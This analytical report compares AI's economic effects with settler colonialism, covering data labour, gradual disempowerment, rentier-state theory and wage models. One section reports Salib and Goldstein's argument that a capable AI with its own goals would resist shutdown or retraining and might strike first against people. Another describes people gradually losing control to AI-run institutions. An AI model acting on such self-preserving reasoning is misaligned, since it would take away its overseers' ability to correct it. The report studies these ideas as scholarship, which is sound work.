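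Wolfe made a similar argument with the literary scholar David Lloyd in 2016. They wrote that nineteenth-century Europe could send abroad the workers its industries did not need, many of whom became settlers. Automation is again leaving people without work, but there are no more continents to send them to. Wolfe and Lloyd acknowledged that capitalism had itself produced these surplus workers, whereas native people had been outside it. But they thought that both groups got in the way of capitalism's expansion, and that governments were therefore finding new uses for methods from the settler colonies.

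### When land is wanted and labour is not

Tania Li, an anthropologist at the University of Toronto, encountered a similar problem during fieldwork in rural Indonesia. In a 2010 article she argued that people across rural Asia were losing their land while too few factory jobs were being created to employ them. Marxists often describe the unemployed as a "reserve army" that employers can call on when business improves and that keeps wages down. Li thought this description was implausible here, because employers were unlikely to hire these people.

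In *Surplus Populations*, a later summary of her research, Li criticises the World Bank for assuming in its 2008 report on agriculture that every country would eventually move its people from farms to factories. Factories can be built in another country, and new jobs in China don't help highlanders pushed off their land on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi.

The experience of those highlanders only partly resembles settler colonialism. Li's *Land's End* (2014) describes how they began planting cacao on land they had shared, which turned it into private property. Some families bought more land, while others fell into debt, sold their plots and found little paid work. The land often went to their own neighbours and relatives.

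Li thought that people in this position could avoid hunger and early death. Her 2010 article contrasts India, where campaigners for a "right to food" had helped win public programmes for the poor, with Indonesia, where the massacre of the organised left in 1965 had removed many people who might have defended the dispossessed. This makes her account easier to test than Veracini's. If she is right, people whose labour nobody wants should do better where they have political allies, as the Gurindji did in Australia.

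### Davies's reply

Davies says it would be absurd to deny that settler states still take Indigenous land, but he rejects the larger claim that capitalism as a whole now works like a settler colony.

Davies thinks Veracini and his allies have argued for this claim mainly by pointing out that two theories look alike. In 2014 Nicholas Brown observed that scholars had come to describe both settler colonialism and primitive accumulation as a structure rather than an event. He admitted that this might be a coincidence, but thought the two processes were more likely intertwined. Veracini and a co-author, Gabriel Piterberg, agreed and called them "essentially alike". Davies replies that this uses a trend in the literature to justify the same trend. Scholars may describe the two processes similarly only because they have been reading the same books. To connect a land seizure in Queensland with the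 sale of a public water company, one would have to find a common cause, such as the same investors or the same laws.

Davies next criticises the concept of primitive accumulation itself, the separation of people from their land. Marx's main example was the enclosure of the commons in England. In 1913 Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German Marxist, argued that capitalism always needs something outside itself to expand into, and Harvey revived her idea in 2003 as accumulation by dispossession. By then an American group called Midnight Notes had already described homelessness, the debt crisis and the collapse of socialism as "new enclosures".

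In 2001 the economist Massimo De Angelis argued that primitive accumulation and ordinary wage labour are basically the same thing, because the first separates people from the means of production and the second keeps them separated. Davies compares the resulting concept to the word "mammal", which covers bears, humans and dolphins. A squatter who takes a Cherokee farm and a hedge fund that profits from a currency crisis may both leave other people poorer, but only the squatter wants the land, so calling both primitive accumulation doesn't help to explain either.

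The third problem is that land has dropped out of the theory. Settlers found land so cheap that Wakefield wanted governments to raise its price. Davies notes, citing Mike Davis's book *Planet of Slums*, that the urban poor today pay high rents for tiny, squalid spaces. He also cites Aaron Benanav's finding that poor urban populations now grow mainly through births in the cities, and less through people losing farms and moving there. In Wolfe and Lloyd's own account, the surplus people of the nineteenth century were the settlers, who emigrated, took over other people's land and earned some of the highest wages in the world. Most of today's poor have nowhere to emigrate to, and many earn too little to live on. Davies concludes that governments now have to deal with surplus populations without being able to export them through settler colonialism.

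He adds that the methods Wolfe and Lloyd have in mind, such as confining people the state sees as enemies, probably come more from franchise colonies than from settler ones. He also finds a contradiction in later writing on elimination. One reviewer of Wolfe's last book argued that a settler state would collapse if it had nobody left to eliminate. This implies that settlers depend on native people, whereas Wolfe originally argued that they do not.

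Davies thinks the theory survives these problems because it supports the moral complaint that capitalism is predatory and so breaks its own rules of fairness. A theory of predation also explains little about the workers whom companies do employ, including factory workers in poorer countries. John Bellamy Foster, another Marxist, makes a related criticism in *Imperialism and White Settler Colonialism in Marxist Theory*. He says the field's focus on a pure logic of elimination has separated settler colonialism from imperialism, exploitation and class.

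Davies is right to criticise Veracini's analogy, and his point about land is the most damaging. Even without a theory of settler colonialism, we can see that people whom no employer needs have lost bargaining power. The settler comparison should also explain why anyone would want them gone, and in a settler colony the reason was their land. In the model of the coloniser's choice, people whose work is worth little and who occupy nothing valuable are neglected rather than replaced, though neglect can be deadly.

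His criticism weakens Li's argument much less, because Li's cases involve actual fields. It also doesn't refute part of Englert's argument. In his essay for Developing Economics, Englert calls settler colonialism a key part of contemporary capitalism and mentions pipelines across Indigenous land in North America, where companies do want particular places and hardly need the people who live there.

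### Data as something to colonise

Writers who compare technology companies to colonisers usually mean that the companies exploit people. Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, defend a theory of "data colonialism" that they have worked on for almost a decade. In a 2019 definition quoted by E-International Relations (2023), they said that data colonialism normalises "the exploitation of human beings through data", as earlier colonisers had taken territory and resources and ruled people for profit. For example, a company whose phone app records where a user goes can sell the record or use it to predict what the user will buy. The company needs the user to keep carrying the phone, much as the Dutch needed Javanese villagers to keep planting.

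In their 2026 essay, Couldry and Mejias reduce colonialism to two principles. Colonisers seize assets around the world for the benefit of an elite, and they have a way of thinking that justifies this. Couldry and Mejias believe AI companies fit this description because they treat almost everything that writers, artists and musicians have made as free material for training their models, and their data centres use a great deal of land and other natural resources. They point out that Pope Leo XIV, in a 2026 encyclical, also used the word "colonialism" to describe the AI industry's power.

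The historian Quinn Slobodian thinks the word "colonialism" is at best a loose metaphor here and that it distracts from ordinary capitalism. "Capitalism is not dead," he writes, "nor do we live in literal empires." Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still organises the world economy. They say they are tracing how colonialism led to its present stage, and that the present is not a copy of the past.

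That reply answers the charge of anachronism, but their two principles are very broad. The Dutch in Java and the settlers of Victoria both seized assets and justified doing so. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish between the two colonies, although only the Dutch colony depended on its native population. So we can't tell from the term "data colonialism" alone whether companies will go on needing the people whose data they take.

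Data also differs from land because a company can copy it without removing the original. A novelist still has her book after a company has used it for training. She has lost some control over her work and may lose income if readers turn to a chatbot instead, but a Kulin family could no longer eat from its yam fields once they had become a sheep run.

A contributor to E-International Relations makes a different objection, that colonial governments used colonies to spread capitalist ways of working and to test methods of rule, as well as to extract resources. The contributor therefore doubts that data has started a new colonial era, but sees older colonial patterns in the data industry, such as aid agencies trying out biometric identification on refugees.

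### Test subjects and hidden workers

Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford looked for such patterns in *Decolonial AI* (2020), before chatbots became widespread. They identified five "sites" where AI continued colonial relationships and classed two as algorithmic exploitation: the hidden work of labelling data and the testing of unfinished systems on people with little legal protection.

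They note that the labelling work brought income and flexible work to places that needed both, but that it paid very little and some of it went to prisoners. Their main example of testing is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They say it tried out its methods in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. It is uncertain how much the company affected either result. They also cite a New Zealand system for predicting which children were at risk of abuse, which they say first targeted Maori. A minister stopped a planned trial of the system in 2015, writing that these were "children, not lab rats".

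A company that tests software on voters needs them temporarily as test subjects. It depends on them less than a plantation depends on its labourers, because it can move to another country once it has its results.

Mohamed and colleagues class two more sites, national AI policies and international development projects, as algorithmic dispossession. They base this term partly on Harvey and use it for rules that concentrate power or assets in a few hands. One of their examples is the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they did not think it reflected their interests. Unequal influence over trade rules is a real problem, but calling it dispossession stretches the term in the way Davies complains about.

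Karen Hao, an American journalist, brought the comparison to a much larger audience with *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She argues that the leading AI companies resemble empires because they take resources that are not theirs, use cheap labour around the world, control much of the research in their field and justify all this with a promise to benefit humanity. Her best evidence is her reporting on individuals. She interviewed Kenyans who had read violent and sexual text for OpenAI's contractor, and described how Venezuelans turned to labelling data when their country's economy collapsed.

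Hao also reported on Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile where residents opposed a Google data centre because of the water it would use. Her comparison of the data centre's water use with that of the district's residents exaggerated the gap, because a mistake over units made the residents' consumption look about a thousand times too small. She later acknowledged the error. The dispute doesn't fit the exploitation model well, because Google wanted a site and a water supply, and a data centre needs few local workers once it is running.

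### What data workers do and earn

Data workers prepare training examples for AI systems and judge what the systems produce. They may outline pedestrians in photographs, for example, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Kirk, in *The Fetish of Autonomy*, names Kenya, the Philippines, India, Venezuela and Brazil as major centres for data labelling and related outsourced work. He thinks companies choose such places for their weak labour laws, favourable exchange rates and young people with internet access. Much of the work comes through online platforms, where a low rating can cut a worker off from further tasks.

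There is no reliable count of these workers. Kirk writes of millions. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people did online gig work, but its estimate includes translators, designers and programmers.

*Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers were taking home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of murder, suicide and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. At the higher-paid end of the market, the American company Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and mark difficult questions for AI models. In October 2025 it said it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average.

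Demand seems to have been moving from general labelling towards specialist work. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Some simple labelling is a counterexample to Kirk's claim that it is "factually wrong" to imagine machines replacing human work through technical progress alone. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform the same tweets and news articles to classify. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each label cost about a thirtieth as much. The experiment still relied on a few people, because trained research assistants had supplied the answers that counted as correct.

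Those reports do not show whether total demand rose or fell in 2026. AI companies rarely publish how many hours of human work they buy, and a company that replaces a hundred labellers with five doctors may spend more while employing far fewer people.

### What would end the dependence

Couldry and Mejias, Mohamed and colleagues, and Hao largely assume that AI companies will keep needing what people produce, such as labels, writing and records of where they go. If this is true, people have something to withhold. Data workers could strike, and writers could refuse to license their books.

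The assumption is weaker for work that people have already done. The Dutch treasury needed a new harvest from Java every year, but an AI company that has copied a newspaper's archive can keep using it after the newspaper closes. The company would still need people to report later news.

Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost the rarer features of the original human data and eventually produced nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that they could avoid this by keeping the original data and adding the machine-written text to it. Both experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones. If the second result holds more widely, companies may always need the existing archive of human writing but have less need for people to add to it.

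Human judgement may be harder to replace than human text. In mathematics and programming, a company can often train a model on problems whose answers another program can check. No such program can reliably check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so companies still ask people to judge.

The assumption would be false if companies could keep improving and updating their systems while using less and less new human material of every kind. Good evidence of this would be a lasting fall in the hours of human work behind each new model, including expert work, with no loss of quality. The companies would also have to manage without new records of how people behave. A fall in Kenyan labelling jobs would not be enough, since the companies might be paying American doctors instead.

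OpenAI's charter gives the company a reason to aim for this. It describes the company's goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and data work is economically valuable. Kirk argues that AI currently depends on hidden labour, but he can imagine a system general enough to do that labour itself. In that case he expects either extreme inequality, with governments managing surplus populations, or a socialist economy with measures such as a universal basic income. Here he moves from the exploitation model to something close to Veracini's.

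AI companies would still need land, electricity and water, which would give people living nearby some power even if nobody needed their labour. In 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly reversed the permit for Google's data centre in Cerrillos, and Google said it would restart the application with a design cooled by air instead of water.

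## AI agents and people whose work is not needed

Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and army recruits, and companies need customers who have earned money. AI companies, for example, pay data workers only while they need the workers' labels and judgements. If AI agents could do nearly all paid work, governments and companies would no longer need most other people either. Researchers disagree about whether institutions would then stop serving people and whether people would still earn enough to live on.

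### Institutions that depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying, because an institution that relies on people's work and thinking suffers when those people are badly off. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

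Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People can buy a coffee mainly because someone pays them for their work. If AI did that work, the money would go to the owners of AI, and businesses would increasingly produce what those owners wanted.

The argument about governments follows the historian Charles Tilly, who thought that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they needed their taxes and military service. Governments also need consent, since they can't force everybody to obey all the time. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. With AI, a government could tax company profits instead of wages, automate much of its security force and detect a protest before it grew. It would then lose less by ignoring its citizens. Wolfe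 made a narrower version of this point when he wrote that native people had no labour to withhold from settlers.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI seems about to acquire, which makes the change come sooner. The companies that profit can then lobby for rules that help them replace more people.

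Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people live comfortably but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools and wider audiences for their art but little influence within the states around them. In the severe outcome they describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

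Their argument is weakest where it moves from a weaker incentive to serve people to a permanent loss of control. They say we can't rely on governments, markets and culture to correct one another, because each can influence the others for good or ill. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape laws and attitudes. But governments did eventually restrict smoking, so this kind of influence can also correct harm. The argument therefore depends on competition punishing every institution that holds back. That is plausible for companies, which can go bankrupt, but much less clear for countries. Denmark has survived competition with other countries despite spending heavily for decades on people who don't work.

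Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution is also dangerous, because if everyone lived on government payments, the government would have economic power over its citizens, who would have little over it. This is a good reason to worry about who controls the payments, but it doesn't show that voters would lose control of them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to an earlier step in the argument, where accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while a tenth of essential work still needed people, those people could bargain hard. This objection makes disempowerment less certain, but the mechanism would still apply in any society where AI can do all essential work.

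### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its people's work. Such a government earns nothing extra by building better schools, because the oil will sell anyway. Drago and Laine expect all governments and large companies to be put in this position by artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can replace human labour generally. Their income would come from AI, so they would have no financial reason to educate people, employ them or support them when they are out of work.

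Drago and Laine think the effect would be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil companies still need some workers, and oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. AI would keep improving, and it could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

Oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who fear revolt spend money on the population. Norway did better still, and its oil fund now holds more than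 $300,000 for every Norwegian.

Drago and Laine suggest that we will know the curse is taking hold when other governments' revenues start to look like those of resource states. By their own figures, oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. We can't use this measure to tell whether a government is about to abandon its people, because the result is almost the same for Norway and Congo.

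The weak step is therefore the claim that a government that doesn't need its citizens' income will neglect them. Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped this because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. They also cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies did not. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used records going back to 1800 and found that reliance on oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Others have replied that the effect appeared after governments nationalised their oil in the 1970s.

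For countries that already have elections and independent courts, the prediction depends on whether AI would damage those institutions. Drago and Laine are more convincing about dictatorships. If Oman's sultan built clinics because he feared a revolt, a ruler with constant surveillance and cheap armed drones might not build them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he treats it as a tail risk, unlikely but very serious. The record of oil states supports that description better than the idea of a curse that most countries should expect.

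### Trading with something better at everything

Many economists doubt that people would run out of paid work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires him because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

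The principle implies that the two will trade, but not that the accountant can live on what he earns. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a person's work for 1. No employer will pay a person much more than that, so the wage tends towards 1. If food, housing and other necessities cost 16 a day, someone who works eight hours needs 2 an hour. She can still find work, and both she and her employer gain from it, but she falls short by 1 for every hour she works. If companies then buy so much land and electricity for AI that her necessities cost 24 a day, the shortfall doubles to 2 an hour, and she would have to work 24 hours a day to cover them.

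| Situation | Cost of an hour's work by AI, and so the wage | Living cost per hour worked | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is cheap | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| AI is cheap and uses much of the land and power | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| AI has more valuable things to do | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that something like the last row is possible. He reasoned that AI will always need computing power (compute), and that the supply at any moment is limited. In his example, one unit of compute can produce a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so using it on medicine would be wasteful, and the human doctor keeps her job even though the AI is five times better at it.

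In Smith's example, cheaper compute could still leave the human doctor with no income. Suppose companies build so many data centres that anyone can buy a unit of compute for $900. A patient who uses it for an AI appointment comes out $100 ahead, so the doctor can charge no more than $100. If compute costs $800, she can't charge anything. Smith answers that a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, so compute never becomes cheap compared with those uses.

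*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a different result. In its model, when compute limits automation, the value of an extra unit of compute falls as the supply grows, because people have already put compute to its best uses. That value then settles at a fixed level above zero. If the model is right, wages don't rise without limit.

Smith himself saw a more serious danger in AI's use of energy. People and AI both need energy and land, whereas only AI needs compute. He compared people to horses, which could still pull things well after the car arrived but took up city land and human effort that owners could use more profitably. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he added that the economic danger of AI is less that it will take jobs than that it will take too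 much land and energy, and he called for some legal limit on data centres. His case for well-paid work therefore depends on something other than energy and land limiting the amount of AI, or on governments imposing a limit.

### How far wages could fall

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below the cost of staying alive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He uses a standard formula for national output, *Y* = *A*·*L*ᵃ·*K*ᵇ·*W*ᶜ, where *A* is technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and the three exponents are positive and add up to one. AGI counts as labour because it can do anything a worker can.

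In this example, the formula's exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI increases labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 94 per cent, because many more workers share the same factories and roads. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half. This loss comes entirely from the fixed supply of land, and doubling the technology term would cancel it.

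Barnett expects better technology to keep wages up for many years, but not for ever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10 to the power of 129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so such growth cannot continue indefinitely. Once technology stops improving, more AI means lower wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a floor under wages, because a shrinking population made the surviving workers more valuable. AI would remove this floor. An AI worker might need less energy than a human body, so wages could fall below what people need to live.

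His argument about physical limits is sound, but it concerns a very distant future and doesn't support his estimate of a one in three chance by 2045. That estimate depends on AI multiplying much faster than factories, power stations and roads. He defends this assumption by pointing out that the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be an enormous project. But he also thinks AI could help people build such things faster, so the estimate is hard to check.

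Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work, if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if an economy must expand it to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, and "supplementary" if the economy can grow without expanding it, such as live performance. He concludes that AI will eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may continue to do some supplementary work without AI.

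In Restrepo's model, a worker earns what it would cost to replace her with compute. If AI needs ten units of compute to do an hour of her work, and each unit could produce 0.1 elsewhere, her wage tends towards 1. Supplementary work that AI leaves to people pays less than the compute to replace it would cost, since otherwise somebody would automate it.

This need not contradict comparative advantage, even though AI doesn't leave people a set of essential jobs to specialise in. Restrepo explains that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may keep producing both goods, and its costs then set the prices of both. In this comparison, AI would be the large country and human workers the small one.

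He also finds that labour's share of national income falls towards zero. If total wages stayed at 100 while output grew from 200 to 10,000, the share would drop from half to 1 per cent without anyone taking a pay cut. By his figures, this limit is some way off. He puts a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and all the world's computers, in a 2023 estimate, at 10²¹. The combined brains of eight billion people were at least 80,000 times more powerful than the computers, and compute would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match them.

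Restrepo's most surprising result is that average wages would be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could move to a zone without AI, rebuild the old economy there, and produce as much as they used to. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, they would be more productive in the zone, and an efficient market would move them there. Average wages must therefore be at least as high as before, although people with particular skills could still lose.

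The zone would need land and energy, however, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if these are scarce, because the workers would have to outbid AI companies for them. He thinks AI would increase the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and rents would rise, and the rents would go to people because they own the land. This is true of people as a whole, but a tenant could earn less and pay more rent.

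Barnett and Restrepo disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both think the cost of AI sets a ceiling on wages. Restrepo is optimistic about wages because the model used treats only compute and human skill as scarce, while Barnett is pessimistic after adding resources that nobody can produce more of. People will always need land and energy to live, so Barnett's assumption is safer in the long run, but neither can say how soon those resources would become scarce enough to matter.

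### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that trade could also prevent conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goal will want to shut it down or retrain it. A capable AI system would have a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goal after being shut down. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first. In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack, while a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If neither attacks, they get 6,000 in total, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

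Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a cancer drug, but not a general promise of peace, because after a betrayal nobody would be left to sue. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have won by attacking.

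They leave out the tendency of people, and perhaps AI systems, to value later gains less than immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but sometimes no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth 1 per cent less than the one before it, an endless series is worth only 300, far less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. Trade beats attack only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent from one deal to the next. That is possible if deals follow one another very quickly, but peace then depends on patience as well as on rights.

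Encouraging evidence from human societies suggests that trade can promote peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other later had less religious violence. Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade. But the people in both cases had roughly similar abilities, and neither side could replace everything the other offered.

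Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. AI systems might at first keep the peace in order to buy resources from people, but once they had the resources, peace would depend on human work remaining valuable. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that wants only to find prime numbers and hires people to maintain its servers, because doing the maintenance itself would take time away from mathematics. But they also note that AI can copy itself, so it is not short of time in the way a person is.

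As in the model of the coloniser's choice, a useful worker would still be at risk if her land and electricity were worth more than her work. Giving AI systems the right to own property could also harm her, because they could buy land and electricity and so help raise her cost of living from 2 to 3. Legal rights for AI might reduce the risk of a fight but make it harder for people to afford what they need.

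### Income and influence without work

Low wages need not make people poor. Barnett says that his forecast concerns wages, not welfare, since people can also live on investments, government payments or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Life after work* (2025) that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as their wages collapsed. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. In the worked example, someone who earns 1 an hour but receives another 3 from shares or the state can cover her living costs even when they reach 3.

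Owning shares protects only the people who have them, and in the United States the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of all shares, while many families own none. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the profits, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Alaska has done something similar with oil, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state fund since 1982, although the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis in 2016.

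Votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Rich countries spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who have stopped working, and politicians rarely dare to cut them. Aboriginal people in Australia's Northern Territory won land rights while their labour was losing its value, with the help of other Australians' votes. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that governments serve only the people they need. But pensioners have the support of workers, who expect to grow old themselves and whose taxes the government still needs. No country has yet tested whether votes would be enough if hardly anyone worked.

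People can also vote only in their own country. If most of the profits from AI went to companies in the United States and China, voters there could demand a share, but a Kenyan who had lost her job could not. Her own government could tax only what was within its jurisdiction. Drago and Laine add that competition between states would discourage generous payments, because a government that taxed its AI companies heavily might fall behind.

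Some people may also want other people to serve them. Smith imagines a society so rich that customers readily pay $300 for a haircut. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He expects human jobs in hospitality, entertainment and live performance to last longer, though with wages that grow more slowly than the economy.

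Another problem is that there may be few such jobs. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than they once kept for work. Customers also need money to pay for human service. Drago and Laine accept that parents would still want human teachers, but they ask who would pay for the schools. A preference for human service therefore spreads income that people already have, and that income must first come from shares, votes or transfers.

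### How much work AI has replaced so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of AI and jobs in the United States, uses records up to June 2026 from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers. It found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap, and the gap for the young has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025.

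The 19 per cent figure compares two groups, and part of the gap could come from faster hiring elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19 per cent of these jobs. The gap is compatible with employers keeping experienced staff and using AI for tasks they once gave to beginners, which would be an early sign of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If companies stop training beginners, they will also have fewer experienced workers in ten years.

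Fortune (2026) reports that when the first version of the study appeared, economists at Google blamed rising interest rates rather than AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, says that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of ADP's data. That start date weakens the AI explanation, however, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and the US central bank had been raising interest rates since March. Higher rates explain a general drop in hiring fairly well, but they explain less well why the gap was still widening in 2026 or why the drop spared older workers in the same occupations.

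According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, researchers in many of these studies score each occupation by how much of it AI could do, or by how much its workers already use AI, and then compare the scores with changes in employment. This can show that the two move together, but it can't show what a particular employer did when it replaced or kept a worker.

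## AI agents compared with settlers, feature by feature

An employer who gives a junior worker's tasks to an AI agent replaces that worker. Settlers in Victoria replaced people too, but they also founded a government, occupied the land and stayed. Most writers who liken AI to colonists, immigrants or mercenaries rely on one or two resemblances, so the feature-by-feature comparison below is this report's own, except where it names someone.

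### A political order of their own

The colonists of Port Phillip had a separate colony by 1851 and an elected parliament by 1856. AI agents have no similar institutions. They run on computers that a company owns or rents, and courts have so far held the company responsible for what they do. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved customer about discounted fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

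An AI agent that belongs to a company could later become independent, as some settlers did. The colonists who founded Jamestown in 1607 worked for the Virginia Company of London, which let them elect an assembly in 1619 and lost its charter in 1624. But the colonists could acquire land and leave it to their children, whereas an AI agent can't own anything.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks this could change soon. In a talk at Davos, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he asked political and business leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. Corporations, some rivers in New Zealand and certain Hindu gods already have this status, but people make decisions for them. An AI system could run a bank account or file a lawsuit itself. If the United States recognised AI systems as legal persons, Harari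 said, other countries would have to decide whether to admit the companies those systems ran.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American company law already allows a founder to write rules that put software in charge of a limited liability company and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Agents therefore lack this feature, and would come closer to having it if they could hold property for purposes that no owner had set.

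### Land, electricity and water

Settlers' sheep ate the yam daisies that Kulin families lived on, so the settlers gained directly at the Kulin's expense. People and AI agents compete most obviously for electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. These figures cover all data-centre work, including email and video. In Ireland, where technology companies have built many data centres, they already used 22 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024.

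This can raise household electricity bills. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, pays power stations in advance to guarantee they will be available. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to those payments for the year starting in June 2025.

Data centre buildings need little land. Ten thousand data centres of 100 acres each would cover a million acres, just over a thousandth of American farmland. Their power supply can need much more. A large site drawing one gigawatt around the clock would need about four gigawatts of solar panels, because panels average about a quarter of their maximum output. Those panels would cover 20,000 acres or more. Data centres also use little of the nation's water, but their use can matter a great deal in a dry district. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley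 National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly what the whole country withdraws from rivers and wells in an hour and a quarter.

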